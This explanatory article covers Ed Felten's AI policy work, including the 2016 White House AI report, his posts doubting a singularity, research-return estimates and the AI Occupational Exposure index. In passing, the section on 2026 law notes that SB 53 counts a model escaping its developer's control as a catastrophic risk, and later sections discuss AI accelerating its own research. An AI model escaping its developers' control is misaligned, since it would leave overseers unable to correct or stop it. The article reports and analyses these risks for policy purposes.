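# Ed Felten on AI policy, jobs exposed to AI, and the singularity

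## Who is Ed Felten, and what did the 2016 White House report say about AI?

Edward William Felten (born 1963) is an American computer scientist who became known for his work in computer security. He earned his doctorate at the University of Washington in 1993 and joined Princeton University's computer science department the same year. With colleagues and students, he defeated the watermarks that a music-industry group had challenged researchers to remove, and later found ways to steal votes on a Diebold voting machine. He directed Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, and from 2011 to 2012 he was the first chief technologist of the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection and competition agency. From 2015 to 2017 he was deputy US chief technology officer in the Obama White House. He retired from Princeton in 2021 and is now chief scientist of Offchain Labs, a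 blockchain company he co-founded.

Felten's reputation on AI rests on a 2016 White House report by a subcommittee he co-chaired, blog posts he wrote alone in 2017 and 2018 about superintelligence and the singularity, and an index he built with Manav Raj and Robert Seamans of how exposed each occupation is to AI.

Narrow AI is AI built for one kind of task, such as chess or translation. General AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), is the 2016 report's term for a system at least as capable as a person across the full range of cognitive tasks. Superintelligence is machine intelligence that outperforms people across all or nearly all cognitive tasks. A possible route to superintelligence is an intelligence explosion, a rapid rise in machine intelligence caused by machines designing better machines, which then design still better ones. The 2016 report uses "singularity" as another name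 for the explosion, though the word also has a stricter mathematical meaning.

### How the report came about

The National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates science policy across the executive branch, published *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* in October 2016, in the last months of the Obama administration. The council's Subcommittee on Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence, formed that May, included twenty departments and agencies, from the Social Security Administration to the CIA, and seven offices of the president's staff. Felten co-chaired the subcommittee for the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), alongside Michael Garris of the National Institute of Standards and Technology.

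OSTP collected opinions before the subcommittee wrote its report. Between late May and early July it co-hosted five public workshops, in Seattle, Washington, D.C., Palo Alto, Pittsburgh and New York, on subjects including law, social good, safety and control, and the economy. More than 2,000 people came in person. A public request for comments drew 161 responses, and in September Felten and Terah Lyons, the subcommittee's executive secretary, published a post about them.

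The subcommittee drafted the report with staff from several agencies, and its parent body, the Committee on Technology, reviewed it and concurred. Many sentences relay what workshop speakers or commenters thought. The computer scientist Alan Bundy (2016), in *Review of "Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence"*, described it as a summary of evidence from a wide variety of sources. The forecast that human-level machine intelligence was "very unlikely" within 20 years appears in a cover letter signed by John Holdren, the president's science adviser, and Megan Smith, the US chief technology officer, but not by Felten. It is fair to hold Felten partly responsible for the report as a co-chair, but quoting any one line as his personal opinion would require support from something he wrote himself.

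### Regulation, fairness and monitoring

The National Science and Technology Council began its discussion of regulation with products that already have safety rules, such as cars and aircraft. The Council said that when a manufacturer adds AI to one of them, regulators should weigh the risks AI may reduce against those it may increase, then ask whether existing rules already cover the risk or need adapting. If a new rule would raise costs or slow useful innovation, regulators should look for a lighter version that doesn't harm safety or fair competition. Most people who answered the request for comments opposed sweeping rules for AI as a field, at least for now, and preferred adapting existing regulation.

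The report used self-driving cars as a worked example. American roads had about one death per 100 million vehicle miles, so to match human drivers, a self-driving car has to handle many rare situations correctly, such as when it must cross a double yellow line to avoid a crash. Machine learning handles a situation better when the training data include something similar. Aviation had ways of sharing incident data across the industry, but carmakers had nothing comparable. The report therefore recommended that the Department of Transportation work with industry and researchers to share more safety data. It also called for agencies to have their own technical experts, with enough "seats at the table" when officials set policy.

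The report treated fairness and safety as related engineering problems. In both, practitioners try to prevent unintended behavior and to produce evidence that gives other people justified confidence in the system. On fairness, for example, the report cited ProPublica's evidence of racial bias in a commercial risk score that some judges used. It also warned that a program that learns from a firm's past hiring decisions may reproduce any bias in them. The report called it a misconception that an algorithm is biased if and only if its developers are. Its safety concern was the move from the "closed world" of the laboratory to an "open world" where unpredictable things happen. It cited the engineers of aircraft, bridges and power plants, who know how to build a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe enough to use. The report described ethics training as necessary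 but insufficient without technical tools.

Jobs they mostly left to a follow-up study, apart from passing on an estimate that low-wage work would suffer most.

Three of the report's recommendations concern monitoring, and they matter more to the long-term argument than their dry wording suggests. Recommendation 10 called for the subcommittee to monitor AI developments, brief senior officials regularly, "especially with regard to milestones", and revise the list of milestones as expert opinion changed. Recommendation 11 called for monitoring other countries' progress as well. Recommendation 12 asked industry to keep the government informed of its progress, including the likelihood of reaching a milestone soon, but companies did not have to comply. The report acknowledged a weakness in this approach, which is that competition might make commercial laboratories more secretive and their progress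 harder to follow.

### The case on long-term risk

The report discusses superintelligence in about a page, plus footnotes. Besides the 20-year statement in the cover letter, the Committee on Technology endorsed what it described as the consensus of private-sector experts, that General AI was at least decades away. The National Science and Technology Council also gave a technical reason. Narrow AI was a collection of separate problems that each seemed to need its own methods, and decades of attempts to generalize those solutions had made little headway. As a historical caution, a footnote noted that the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted in 1957 that computers would beat people at chess within ten years, but it took forty.

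The forecast is hard to reconcile with other evidence in the same report. Footnote 14 gives the range of expert opinion on General AI as "from 2030 to centuries from now". A survey cited some pages later found that half of the AI researchers who responded thought General AI at least 50 percent likely by 2040. Someone who gives even odds for 2040 can hardly call 2036 "very unlikely". The report describes the survey's predictions as highly uncertain, which is reasonable, but the same doubt applies to its own. It cites a review of technology forecasts which found that predictions more than ten years ahead were rarely better than coin-flips.

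The report's main text describes the idea of an intelligence explosion neutrally and says that the worst version ends in human extinction. Footnote 15 says it is "far from certain" that such explosive growth is likely, or even possible, and that machine intelligence could plausibly keep rising gradually after it passes the human level. The footnote leaves superintelligence open and questions only the speed. Speed matters a good deal for policy, because a gradual rise gives governments time to see what is happening and respond.

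The Committee on Technology argued that the right federal policies for the near to medium term are "almost exactly the same" whether or not fears about superintelligent General AI are justified. It said the best way to prepare for speculative longer-term risks is to address the security, privacy and safety risks of existing systems, and to fund research on longer-term capabilities and how to manage them. It therefore concluded that concerns about superintelligent General AI "should have little impact on current policy".

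The logic is sound as far as it goes. If the best policy depends on whether the fears are justified, a government has to weigh how likely they are to be justified and how much harm each mistake would do. If the same policy is best either way, it can act without settling an argument about the far future. A reader who expected General AI in 2035 instead of 2060 could still accept the conclusion, provided the two sets of policies really did coincide. However, whether they coincide depends partly on the date. Basic research and better safety engineering are sensible on either view if General AI is decades away, but if it is only a few years away, someone who takes the fears seriously will want measures that a skeptic would consider a waste. The argument therefore depends on the forecast more than the "same policies" sentence implies.

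Reactions to the report at the time were mixed. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group founded on worries about superintelligent machines, called it "very promising" in *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016) and singled out its recommendation to invest in research on longer-term capabilities. Bill Hibbard was much less pleased in *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI* (2016). He objected to a remark that many people had compared the promise of AI to advances in mobile computing, and put that comparison in a mock quiz between the hookah and the evolution of the human brain. He suspected that the very smart people at OSTP knew they were understating AI's impact and did so to avoid alarming the public.

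The report partly answers this criticism. The comparison to mobile computing comes from a passage about applications for the public good, where the report attributes it to others. The cover letter predicts that machines will reach and exceed human performance "on more and more tasks". The section on long-term risk accepts that "prudence dictates some attention" to harmful superintelligence, and says only that this concern should not be the main driver of policy. These passages answer the charge that the White House ignored the subject, but they are a weaker answer to Hibbard's complaint about proportion, since the report spends several pages on drones and self-driving cars and only one on a possibility that includes human extinction.

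### The case in 2026

The cover letter's 20-year forecast runs until late 2036, and half that time has passed. It would fail outright only if General AI arrived before then, but it already looks much weaker than it did. General AI in the report's full sense would have to match people at every cognitive task, and current models remain uneven. Even so, its arrival in the next ten years can no longer comfortably be called "very unlikely", and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, now expects AI able to replace the best human AI researchers as soon as 2027.

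The report's milestones are a better test of progress toward General AI than any predicted date. Officials asked researchers what would show that General AI might be approaching, and the National Science and Technology Council recorded three kinds of answer.

Some researchers expected Narrow AI to broaden until a single system could handle a wide range of less structured tasks. This has happened for work at a computer, where one model can draft a contract, debug a program, work through a proof and plan a trip. But the report's example was a housecleaning robot as capable as a person at the full range of routine housework, and that robot does not exist yet.

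Others looked for unification, a single method that could do what had previously taken several, and this has fairly clearly happened. Large neural networks, trained first to predict text and other data and then refined by further training, now do translation, question answering, programming and image description, which in 2016 were separate fields with separate tools. This also removes the main technical reason for the forecast, since the supposed gulf between Narrow and General AI rested on each application needing its own method.

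A third group pointed to specific technical problems, above all transfer learning, which means using what was learned on one task to do others. The milestone was a model that learned to translate English to Spanish and could apply what it learned to Chinese and French, or to writing poetry in Russian. Any leading chatbot can do all of these, so the milestone as written has been passed. Transfer learning is still not fully solved, because people learn some new skills from far fewer examples than machines need.

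Two of the milestones have been met and the third has been met in part, but even meeting all three would not prove that General AI is close. They came from rival theories about the path to General AI, and researchers who favored one did not necessarily accept the others. The progress still matters for policy, because under Recommendation 10 officials were supposed to report these milestones to their superiors. A government that followed the 2016 advice would by now be reconsidering the assumption that General AI is decades away.

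Legislators have begun to write rules specifically for the developers of the most advanced models, which is a different approach from adapting the rules for cars and aircraft. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents, and protects employees who raise concerns. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties starting in January 2027. These laws seem to undercut the "same policies" argument only in part. A person who thinks superintelligence is a fantasy can still want to know about a model that helps somebody build a biological weapon or attack a power grid, and the reporting duties look a lot like a legally binding version of Recommendation 12. But SB 53 also counts a model's escape from its developer's control among the catastrophic risks that companies must address, so current law now covers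 the long-term worry too.

Proposals to pace development are harder to reconcile with the argument of 2016. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) that government should have power to block risky training, and that developers should wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Such a delay costs money and postpones benefits, so it makes little sense unless fast, machine-driven progress is a serious danger. The case for it therefore depends on how probable that danger is, which the Committee on Technology hoped to leave out of the calculation.

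None of this shows that the advice was bad when the committee gave it. In 2016 there was no AI system whose development was worth pacing, and supporting safety research was about the most useful thing a worried government could do. The stronger criticism is that institutions able to inspect or restrain AI developers take years to build, and an official who gave more weight to the 2030 end of the expert range might have started on them earlier. The claim only ever covered the near and medium term, which has probably ended.

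### Congress, the privacy board and the International AI Safety Report

Felten continued to advise on AI after he left the White House. In December 2017, he testified before a Senate Commerce subcommittee at a hearing on machine learning and digital decision-making.

He then joined the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), a small federal agency that reviews counterterrorism programs and advises on whether they protect privacy and civil liberties. President Trump nominated him in 2018. The board's remit included security agencies' use of AI, and in July 2024 it held a public forum on AI in counterterrorism.

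On January 21, 2025, a White House personnel official emailed Felten and his fellow board member Travis LeBlanc to say that they must resign within two days or lose their posts, according to the Clearinghouse's case history, *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board*. Neither resigned, and LeBlanc and Felten's (2025) *Complaint* dates their removal to January 27. Just Security reported that the removal left the board with one active member and without the quorum it needs to begin new projects. The two men sued, arguing that the president could not dismiss members of an independent watchdog without cause. Judge Reggie Walton agreed in May 2025 and ordered the board to continue treating them as members.

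On July 1 the D.C. Circuit (2025), the federal appeals court in Washington, suspended the order. It found the government likely to win because the statute does not clearly limit the president's power to remove members. That October the court put the appeal on hold until the Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter*, a case about the Federal Trade Commission, according to Bloomberg Law's *Appeal of Trump's Privacy-Board Firings Put on Hold by D.C. Cir* (2025). The justices ruled on June 29, 2026 that presidents have unlimited authority to fire members of independent agencies, according to Law360's *High Court Strikes Down Presidential Firing Limits*.

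That ruling makes a win for Felten and LeBlanc unlikely, though their appeal was still open in mid-November. In *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog*, Hannah James (2026) was then still urging the appeals court to preserve the board's independence. Four days later, Jack Birle (2026) reported in *DC Circuit weighs Trump's takeover of two agencies after Slaughter ruling* that a panel had considered removals at two obscure government boards, one of which is probably the PCLOB. The latest known ruling on Felten's removal is therefore still the July 2025 suspension. The outcome would now have little practical effect for him, because his term expired on January 29, 2025, and the law let him stay on for at most a year after that, whereas LeBlanc's term runs to 2028.

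Felten also advised on the International AI Safety Report, a survey of research on the capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI that grew out of the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England. He is listed as an adviser in the interim edition of 2024 and the first full edition of January 2025, but not among the senior advisers in the February 2026 edition. Advisers comment on drafts produced by the writing team, and the chair, computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, has final responsibility for the text. The 2025 edition carries a disclaimer that it does not necessarily represent the views of any individual in the writing or advisory groups. The lists therefore don't show whether Felten agreed with the reports' conclusions.

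## Why did Felten doubt the singularity, and does the argument hold?

In *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a 2017 post on his Princeton center's blog, Felten called it "almost certain" that machines will one day be more intelligent than people, and thought that many of his readers could well live to see it. But he doubts that this will happen in an intelligence explosion.

In the post, Felten responded to the writer Kevin Kelly, who had argued in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017) that intelligence has many dimensions, so the idea of being "smarter than humans" is meaningless. A squirrel can remember where it hid several thousand acorns, which no person can do, but nobody ranks squirrels above people. Felten accepted that intelligence may have many dimensions but thought Kelly's conclusion was plainly wrong. Playing center field in baseball takes running, throwing, hitting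 and judging pitches, and every major league center fielder is far better than Felten at each of them, so it makes perfect sense to call such a player better at the job. In the same way, a machine that beat people on every dimension of intelligence would be smarter than them. He inferred that machines would probably overtake people gradually, in one ability after another.

The 2016 report's footnote on explosive growth took a similar position. Felten turned to the question of speed in four posts in 2018.

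### Good's argument and the literal singularity

Felten began *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity* (2018) with a 1965 paper by the British mathematician I. J. Good, who imagined an "ultraintelligent" machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design an even better machine, and Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion.

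Felten treated the singularity as a claim about growth rates. A quantity grows exponentially when its increase is proportional to its size. A bank account paying 1% interest grows this way, doubling in about 70 years. Computing power also grew exponentially for roughly fifty years, doubling every 18 months and becoming about ten billion times greater. Exponential growth never makes a quantity infinite, however. A literal singularity requires doubling times that shrink toward zero fast enough to fit infinitely many doublings into a finite time. If the first doubling takes a year, the next six months, the next three months and so on, the quantity passes every finite value within two years. Felten knew of no theoretical reason to expect this of machine intelligence, and wrote that "virtually nothing" in the natural or human world grows faster than exponentially.

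The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano disputed that last claim in a comment. Economic output has grown roughly exponentially since 1950, he wrote, but over a longer period almost every measure of human output has grown faster than exponentially. Population once grew at 0.001% a year, later at 0.01%, then 0.1%, then 1%. Christiano agreed that growth rates cannot rise forever, but asked whether they could still reach 10% or 100% a year, which most people would count as a singularity. Felten replied to two other readers under the post but not to Christiano.

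Christiano was right about the history, but the same history shows how such growth can end. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted world population data to a curve that reached infinity in 2026. Population growth has slowed instead. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad recounts the episode and cites a projection that the population will level off at around 11 billion by 2100. Felten therefore has good reason to reject a literal infinity, but few of his opponents needed one, since an economy that doubled every year for a decade would be about a thousand times larger.

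### Chess and diminishing returns

In *Singularity Skepticism 2*, Felten asked whether ordinary exponential growth would amount to an explosion. His main evidence was computer chess. From the 1980s on, computers became exponentially faster and chess algorithms improved at a similar pace, yet the best programs' Elo ratings rose in a nearly straight line. A lead of 100 Elo points means an expected score of 64% at any level of play. Exponential improvements in hardware and algorithms had therefore produced linear gains in playing skill.

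Felten then supposed that designing machines is like playing chess, so that a designer's output rises only with the logarithm of its intelligence. If I is intelligence and k a constant, then

dI/dt = k log I.

Dividing by log I and integrating over a time T gives ∫ dI / log I = kT. When I is large, the integral is close to I / log I, so I is close to kT log I. Since I is roughly proportional to T apart from a logarithm, log I is close to log T, and I grows like T log T. Felten called this "barely more than linear". A machine whose intelligence had risen from a thousand units to a million would improve its successor only twice as fast as before.

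Changing the assumption about returns greatly changes the predicted future. Suppose dI/dt = k I^p, where I is intelligence and p measures how strongly it feeds back into its own growth. Every case in the table starts with the same level of intelligence and an initial growth rate of 10% a year.

| p | After 10 years | After 50 years | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.3 times larger | 12 times larger | grows with the square of time |
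| 1 | 2.7 times | 148 times | exponential, never infinite |
| 1.1 | 2.9 times | 1,024 times | infinite in year 100 |
| 2 | infinite | – | infinite in year 10 |

The underlying disagreement between Good and Felten is about p. The first three cases are hard to tell apart after ten years, so early data cannot easily settle the dispute.

Felten did not claim to know the answer. He described it as a question for computational complexity theory, the study of how much more a computer can achieve with more resources. He had studied that theory and found diminishing returns "very plausible", so he concluded that people who predict an explosion have the burden of proof. That seems right, and it is enough to reject Good's "unquestionably". The T log T result is weaker because it depends entirely on its opening assumption. The chess graph shows how playing strength changes with computing power and better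 algorithms, but not how quickly a stronger designer would produce the next one, since the engines on the graph were not designing other engines.

Superintelligence could also arrive early even if progress is linear. When Kelly asked the futurist Ray Kurzweil for evidence of exponential gains in AI, Kurzweil answered that each new level of ability takes an exponential improvement in computing and algorithms, so levels arrive linearly. Felten saw the same pattern in chess, but Kurzweil thought that few levels remained and kept his forecast of 2029.

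### Elo, its exponential twin and perfect play

Several readers objected that Elo is a compressed scale, and Felten answered them in *Singularity Skepticism 3*. Elo predicts results from the difference between two ratings. Exponentiating every rating gives a scale Felten called ExpElo, which predicts the same results from the ratio between two ratings. A straight line in Elo becomes an exponential curve in ExpElo. Felten conceded that anyone can rescale any growing measure this way, but he thought Elo was the more natural scale. Chess officials adopted it long before the AI debate, and the US Chess Federation's skill classes are each 200 Elo points wide.

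That is a good reason to use Elo for sorting tournament players. It is much less clear why Elo should be the right scale for forecasting self-improvement, where what matters is how much research a system can do. One reader, Sami Liedes, argued that we can only rank players from worse to better, so every numerical scale is arbitrary and its growth rate proves nothing. Felten replied that this was "arguably correct for chess", but that other tasks have an obvious measure, such as the error rate in image recognition. This was a large concession, because he had relied heavily on chess in his argument.

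The same difficulty affects the T log T result. Exponentiating that curve gives T^T, which grows faster than any exponential. But exponentiating a measure or taking its logarithm cannot create or remove a literal singularity, because if a quantity reaches infinity on some date, so does its logarithm. It is therefore better to ask whether p exceeds 1 than whether a line on a graph is straight.

Felten also argued that progress in chess was about to stop on either scale. A player who makes a wrong move 1% of the time errs about once every two games, if a game lasts fifty moves. On Felten's simplified count, that player draws half its games against a perfect opponent and so earns at least 25% of the points, which puts perfect play no more than about 200 Elo points above the player. Research by Ken Regan suggested a ceiling of around 3600. Felten put the leading engine, Stockfish, at about 3400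 and AlphaZero, a self-taught program from Google's DeepMind, at perhaps 3500. Ratings had been rising by about 50 points a year, so he expected them to "flatline within a few years".

Stockfish kept improving. In *Estimating Idea Production*, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) tracked it from 2013 to 2024 and found the largest jump in 2020, when its developers added a small neural network for judging positions. They converted Elo gains into computing savings, counting roughly 100 points as a doubling of efficiency, and found that the engine's efficiency grew by about 55% a year. So progress did not level off as soon as Felten expected, and the readers who thought AlphaZero's learning methods had changed the picture were at least partly right. Chess must still have a ceiling, but it is hard to tell from current ratings how close the engines are to it, because Elo only compares players within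 one pool.

Another reader, Michael Morehouse, asked whether a machine that stops "growing up" might start "growing out", since people can copy a near-perfect player without limit. Felten answered that nobody had much reason to make so many copies, and that they would hardly change human existence. That is true for chess, but people would have good reason to copy a capable researcher, and those copies could change human existence.

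### Avoiding errors

Felten's fourth post, *Singularity Skepticism 4*, deals with tasks that have right and wrong answers, such as recognizing faces. People's error rate stays constant, while the machine's falls exponentially and eventually drops below it. Until then the machine adds nothing, because people do the job better. Afterwards its advantage grows quickly, then levels off as its error rate approaches zero.

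If people err 5% of the time, and a right answer is worth a dollar and a wrong one nothing, then people produce an average of 95 cents of value per decision, and a perfect machine could add only five cents. If the machine's error rate halves every year, it achieves half of that gain within a year of matching people and seven-eighths within three years. Over a long period, a graph of the machine's value per decision looks like a single step.

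The arithmetic is correct, and it describes many real uses of AI quite well. Felten admitted that it ignores how a better answer to one task may help with others, and how people may want more of something once it improves. It also ignores cost. A machine that makes as many errors as people but costs a hundredth as much still adds a lot of value. One reader asked whether a sudden improvement across nearly every field would not itself be a kind of singularity.

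Research fits the model badly in any case, so a ceiling of five points on face recognition doesn't imply a ceiling on discovery. On an unsolved problem, people's success rate so far is zero, and nobody knows in advance how much a solution will be worth or what further problems it will open up.

Felten ended by promising a post on how different AI tasks are connected, and on the singularity "in a world where task-specific AI is all we have". He had earlier promised another on why, if its theorists are right, the singularity hasn't already happened. The index to the series lists only four posts, and neither of these is among them. His argument most needed the one on connections, because the objections to his use of chess and face recognition both concern whether evidence from separate, bounded tasks applies to AI research as a whole.

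### Later evidence on returns to research

Thorstad has since made a fuller case for Felten's side. Like Felten, he is willing to grant that machines may approach human intelligence, but he objects to the assumptions about growth. He thinks that claims of sustained explosive growth need extraordinary evidence, that ideas get harder to find, that a single bottleneck can slow the whole process, and that growth runs into physical limits. He also argues that performance grows much more slowly than computing power. In chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil exploration, exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in performance.

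That last argument has the same problem with scales. The evidence that ideas get harder to find is stronger. The research productivity behind Moore's Law, the steady doubling of computer hardware's capacity, fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014. This does not rule out an explosion, because automated research would add researchers as well as use up ideas, and the outcome depends on which effect is larger.

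Economists have a standard equation for that contest. Let A be the efficiency of some technology and E the research effort spent on it. Then

(1/A) dA/dt = θ A^(−β) E^λ.

Here β measures how fast ideas get harder to find, λ measures how much extra research effort speeds up progress, and θ is a constant. Suppose AI does all the research, running on a fixed stock of computers. Software that is twice as efficient lets the same machines do twice as much research, so E rises in proportion to A. Substituting gives dA/dt proportional to A^(1 + λ − β), which is the earlier equation with p = 1 + λ − β. Growth becomes explosive exactly when λ is larger than β, that is, when the ratio r = λ/β is above 1. The research group Epoch AI explains this threshold in *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, and Erdil and colleagues estimated r for several fields.

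| Field | Estimate of r | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| US economy | 0.25 | standard error 0.06 |
| Chess (Stockfish) | 0.83 | standard error 0.15 |
| Linear programming | 1.08 | 90% range 0.25 to 3.10 |
| Computer vision | 1.44 | 90% range 0.82 to 2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.58 | 90% range 0.46 to 3.67 |
| Solvers for logic problems | 3.54 | 90% range 1.28 to 6.90 |

Chess has the best data, and it gives Felten some support because the estimate is below 1. But the estimate is only about one standard error below 1, and it is far less pessimistic than T log T. The fitted values give p of about 0.92. If efficiency started out growing at a continuous rate of 100% a year, it would rise about 65-fold in five years, compared with 148-fold for a true exponential. Growth that fast would still be disruptive, even though it eventually slows.

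The last four rows deserve less confidence because the researchers had only one average rate of progress and a count of publishing authors for each subject. Without further assumptions, such data allow little more than a simple division of growth rates. For chess, this gives 2.4, nearly three times the careful estimate. Epoch AI also says in *The least understood driver of AI progress* that much of what people call algorithmic progress may come from better training data.

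Kelly raised another problem in 2017. He used the word "thinkism" for the mistaken belief that only a shortage of intelligence holds progress back. He argued that no mind could work out how cells age just by reading the existing literature and thinking about it, because somebody has to run the experiments. AI research also needs experiments, and they use computing power. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill looked at OpenAI's spending and staff from 2022 to 2025 and guessed that computing accounts for about two-thirds of research input. If the supply of researchers grows while computing stays fixed, this cuts the effective value of r to a third, which puts all their estimates for AI below 1.

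Felten didn't make this argument, but it is probably the best one now available for his conclusion. It depends on computing power staying fixed, but AI companies keep buying more. Epoch AI considers accelerating growth likely if companies automate research and expand their computing power at the same time. The estimates could also be too low, because a lab benefits from outside work that its own accounts don't include.

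It is also unclear how much a copy of a researcher is worth. Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought and a co-author defend the possibility of an explosion in *Rebooting the Singularity*. In the online discussion of the paper, the co-author imagined copying Ava, a talented engineer at a leading lab, and argued that hiring more people means accepting weaker candidates, whereas every copy of Ava would be as good as the original. A commenter replied that a company staffed only by Avas would have all her blind spots, and that science advances through disagreement. *Rebooting the Singularity* also separates a strong version of the singularity hypothesis from a weak one, and argues that the weak version is much easier to defend and nearly as worrying for safety. Felten's posts contain few arguments against the weak version, because nearly everything in them is consistent with a burst of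 rapid progress that later fades.

### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

There is now some direct evidence. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, estimated in 2026 that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as its historical rate, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast would be unsurprising. It guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. The AI Futures Project reacted strongly. Its forecasts had barely moved in August, when Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) published *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all judged in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI able to replace the best human researchers was likely to arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. Before that, even Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected such AI soonest, had given only even odds of its arriving before 2029. *Q3.5 Timelines Update*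 also gives a 35 to 65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

A doubled pace is evidence against the view that machines would be of little help in designing machines, but it does not show that p is above 1. Automating part of a job speeds it up once, even where returns diminish, and Anthropic's computing power was also growing during that time. The forecasters also changed their estimate a lot in three months, and its range is wide. A better test would track the speed-up as the models improve, with computing power held constant. Ho and Whitfill suggest giving groups of researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and measuring how much each group invents.

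## How does the AI Occupational Exposure index work?

Felten's posts on the singularity treated AI as a collection of separate abilities that improve at different speeds. He took the same approach to jobs in a series of papers with Manav Raj and Robert Seamans, two business-school researchers. Earlier studies of automation had mostly estimated how likely machines were to replace each kind of worker. But past technologies replaced some workers and made others more productive, and nobody could say in advance whether AI would replace accountants, for example, or help them. The three researchers designed their AI Occupational Exposure index (AIOE) so that it didn't depend on the answer. It scores each occupation by its exposure, meaning how much the abilities the job needs overlap with what AI can do.

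### The first version

For the first version of the index, Felten, Raj and Seamans estimated which occupations had changed most because of advances in AI between 2010 and 2015, in *A Method to Link Advances in Artificial Intelligence to Occupational Abilities* (2018). They checked the result against the government's planned updates to its job descriptions. They had explained the method in a December 2017 draft, *Linking Advances in Artificial Intelligence to Skills, Occupations, and Industries*.

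They began with data from the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group that was tracking AI results in 16 categories, and calculated a rate of progress for each. With help from computer science PhD students, they then built a matrix linking the categories to the 52 abilities in O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of what each occupation requires. They used this to calculate AI's effect on each ability. For each occupation, they weighted these effects by how much the occupation uses each ability, then added them up.

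Airline pilots came first, followed by physicists and surgeons. Telemarketers came second from the bottom, just above models. The rates of progress partly explain this odd ranking. Real-time video games had the fastest rate, at 0.271, and image recognition had 0.230, but language modeling had only 0.013. The index counted seven categories, including conversation and writing computer programs, as zero because the EFF had little or no data on their past progress. The first version therefore gave almost no weight to the technology that produced ChatGPT five years later. A later index, *AI exposure DAIOE*, again uses measured progress, this time from 140 benchmarks.

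### The 2021 method, step by step

In *Occupational, industry, and geographic exposure to artificial intelligence* (2021), Felten, Raj and Seamans turned the method into a forward-looking index. They dropped the rates of progress, replaced the students' matrix with a survey, and adjusted for the fact that some jobs need more abilities than others.

They chose ten applications for which the EFF had recorded progress since 2010. Two are games (abstract strategy games such as chess, and real-time video games), three deal with pictures (image recognition, image generation and answering questions about images), three with text (language modeling, translation and reading comprehension), and two with sound (recognizing speech and instrumental music). None of the ten involves handling physical objects or is specifically about writing software, and both omissions affect the rankings.

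The researchers then surveyed gig workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small tasks, about how closely each application relates to each ability. They used the responses to give each of the 520 pairs a score x between 0 and 1. The whole index depends on these scores, which measure how related people think AI is to an ability, not how well any machine performs. The matrix of scores stayed consistent when the researchers used only respondents with graduate degrees, or only those with computing or engineering degrees.

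An ability's score is the sum of its links to the ten applications:

A_j = x_1j + x_2j + … + x_10j.

An ability's score is the sum of its links to the ten AI applications, so an ability with a link of 0.5 to every application scores 5, and the maximum is 10. This gives each application equal weight, even though some overlap, such as image recognition and answering questions about images. Felten and colleagues preferred equal weights to inventing their own, and found that other sets of applications gave similar results, because all ten relate most strongly to cognitive and sensory abilities.

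O*NET rates every ability in every occupation for importance, from 1 to 5, and for level, up to 7. (The 2021 paper calls the second rating "prevalence" and gives its minimum as 1, but its own example for chief executives includes zeros.) The index multiplies the two ratings to get a weight. For chief executives, oral expression has an importance of 4.38 and a level of 5, so its weight is 21.9. Static strength has a level of 0, so it drops out. If L is level and I is importance, the score of occupation k is

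AIOE_k = Σ_j (A_j × L_jk × I_jk) / Σ_j (L_jk × I_jk).

This is a weighted average of the ability scores. The researchers first divided each rating by its maximum so that level and importance would count equally, but this scales the top and bottom of the fraction by the same factor, so the score doesn't change.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose there are only two abilities, written comprehension with a score of 6 and static strength with a score of 1. If their weights in an office job are 20 and 1, the job scores (6 × 20 + 1 × 1) / 21 = 121/21, or about 5.8. A manual job with weights of 4 and 20 scores (6 × 4 + 1 × 20) / 24 = 44/24, or about 1.8.

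A third job that needs a lot of both, with weights of 20 and 20, has a total of 140, more than the office job's 121, but an average of only 3.5. The 2018 method used totals, which favored jobs that need many abilities. By total exposure, surgeons ranked third, 3.28 standard deviations above the mean, and physicists ranked fourth, at 3.14. By average exposure, physicists were still high, in 61st place, but surgeons fell to 387th, almost exactly in the middle. Physicists rely mainly on cognitive abilities, while surgeons also need physical, sensory and motor ones.

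The adjustment makes sense for measuring how much of a job overlaps with AI. It is less helpful for judging whether AI will change surgery, because needing steady hands doesn't make a surgeon's reasoning less exposed.

Finally, the researchers averaged the scores of closely related occupations, which reduced the number of occupations from 832 to 774, and rescaled the scores to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. A score of 1 therefore means exposure one standard deviation above the average occupation, and a negative score means only that exposure is below average. The scores don't measure what percentage of a job AI can do.

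### From occupations to industries and counties

An industry's score is the average of its occupations' scores, weighted by how many people the industry employed in each occupation in 2019. For example, if three-quarters of an industry's workers have a job that scores 1 and the rest have a job that scores −1, the industry scores 0.5. A county's score is the average of its industries' scores, weighted by the county's employment in each industry.

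Because of this second step, the county index treats each industry as if it had the same mix of jobs everywhere. A worker at a bank's headquarters counts the same as one at a rural branch, so the index probably understates the differences between counties.

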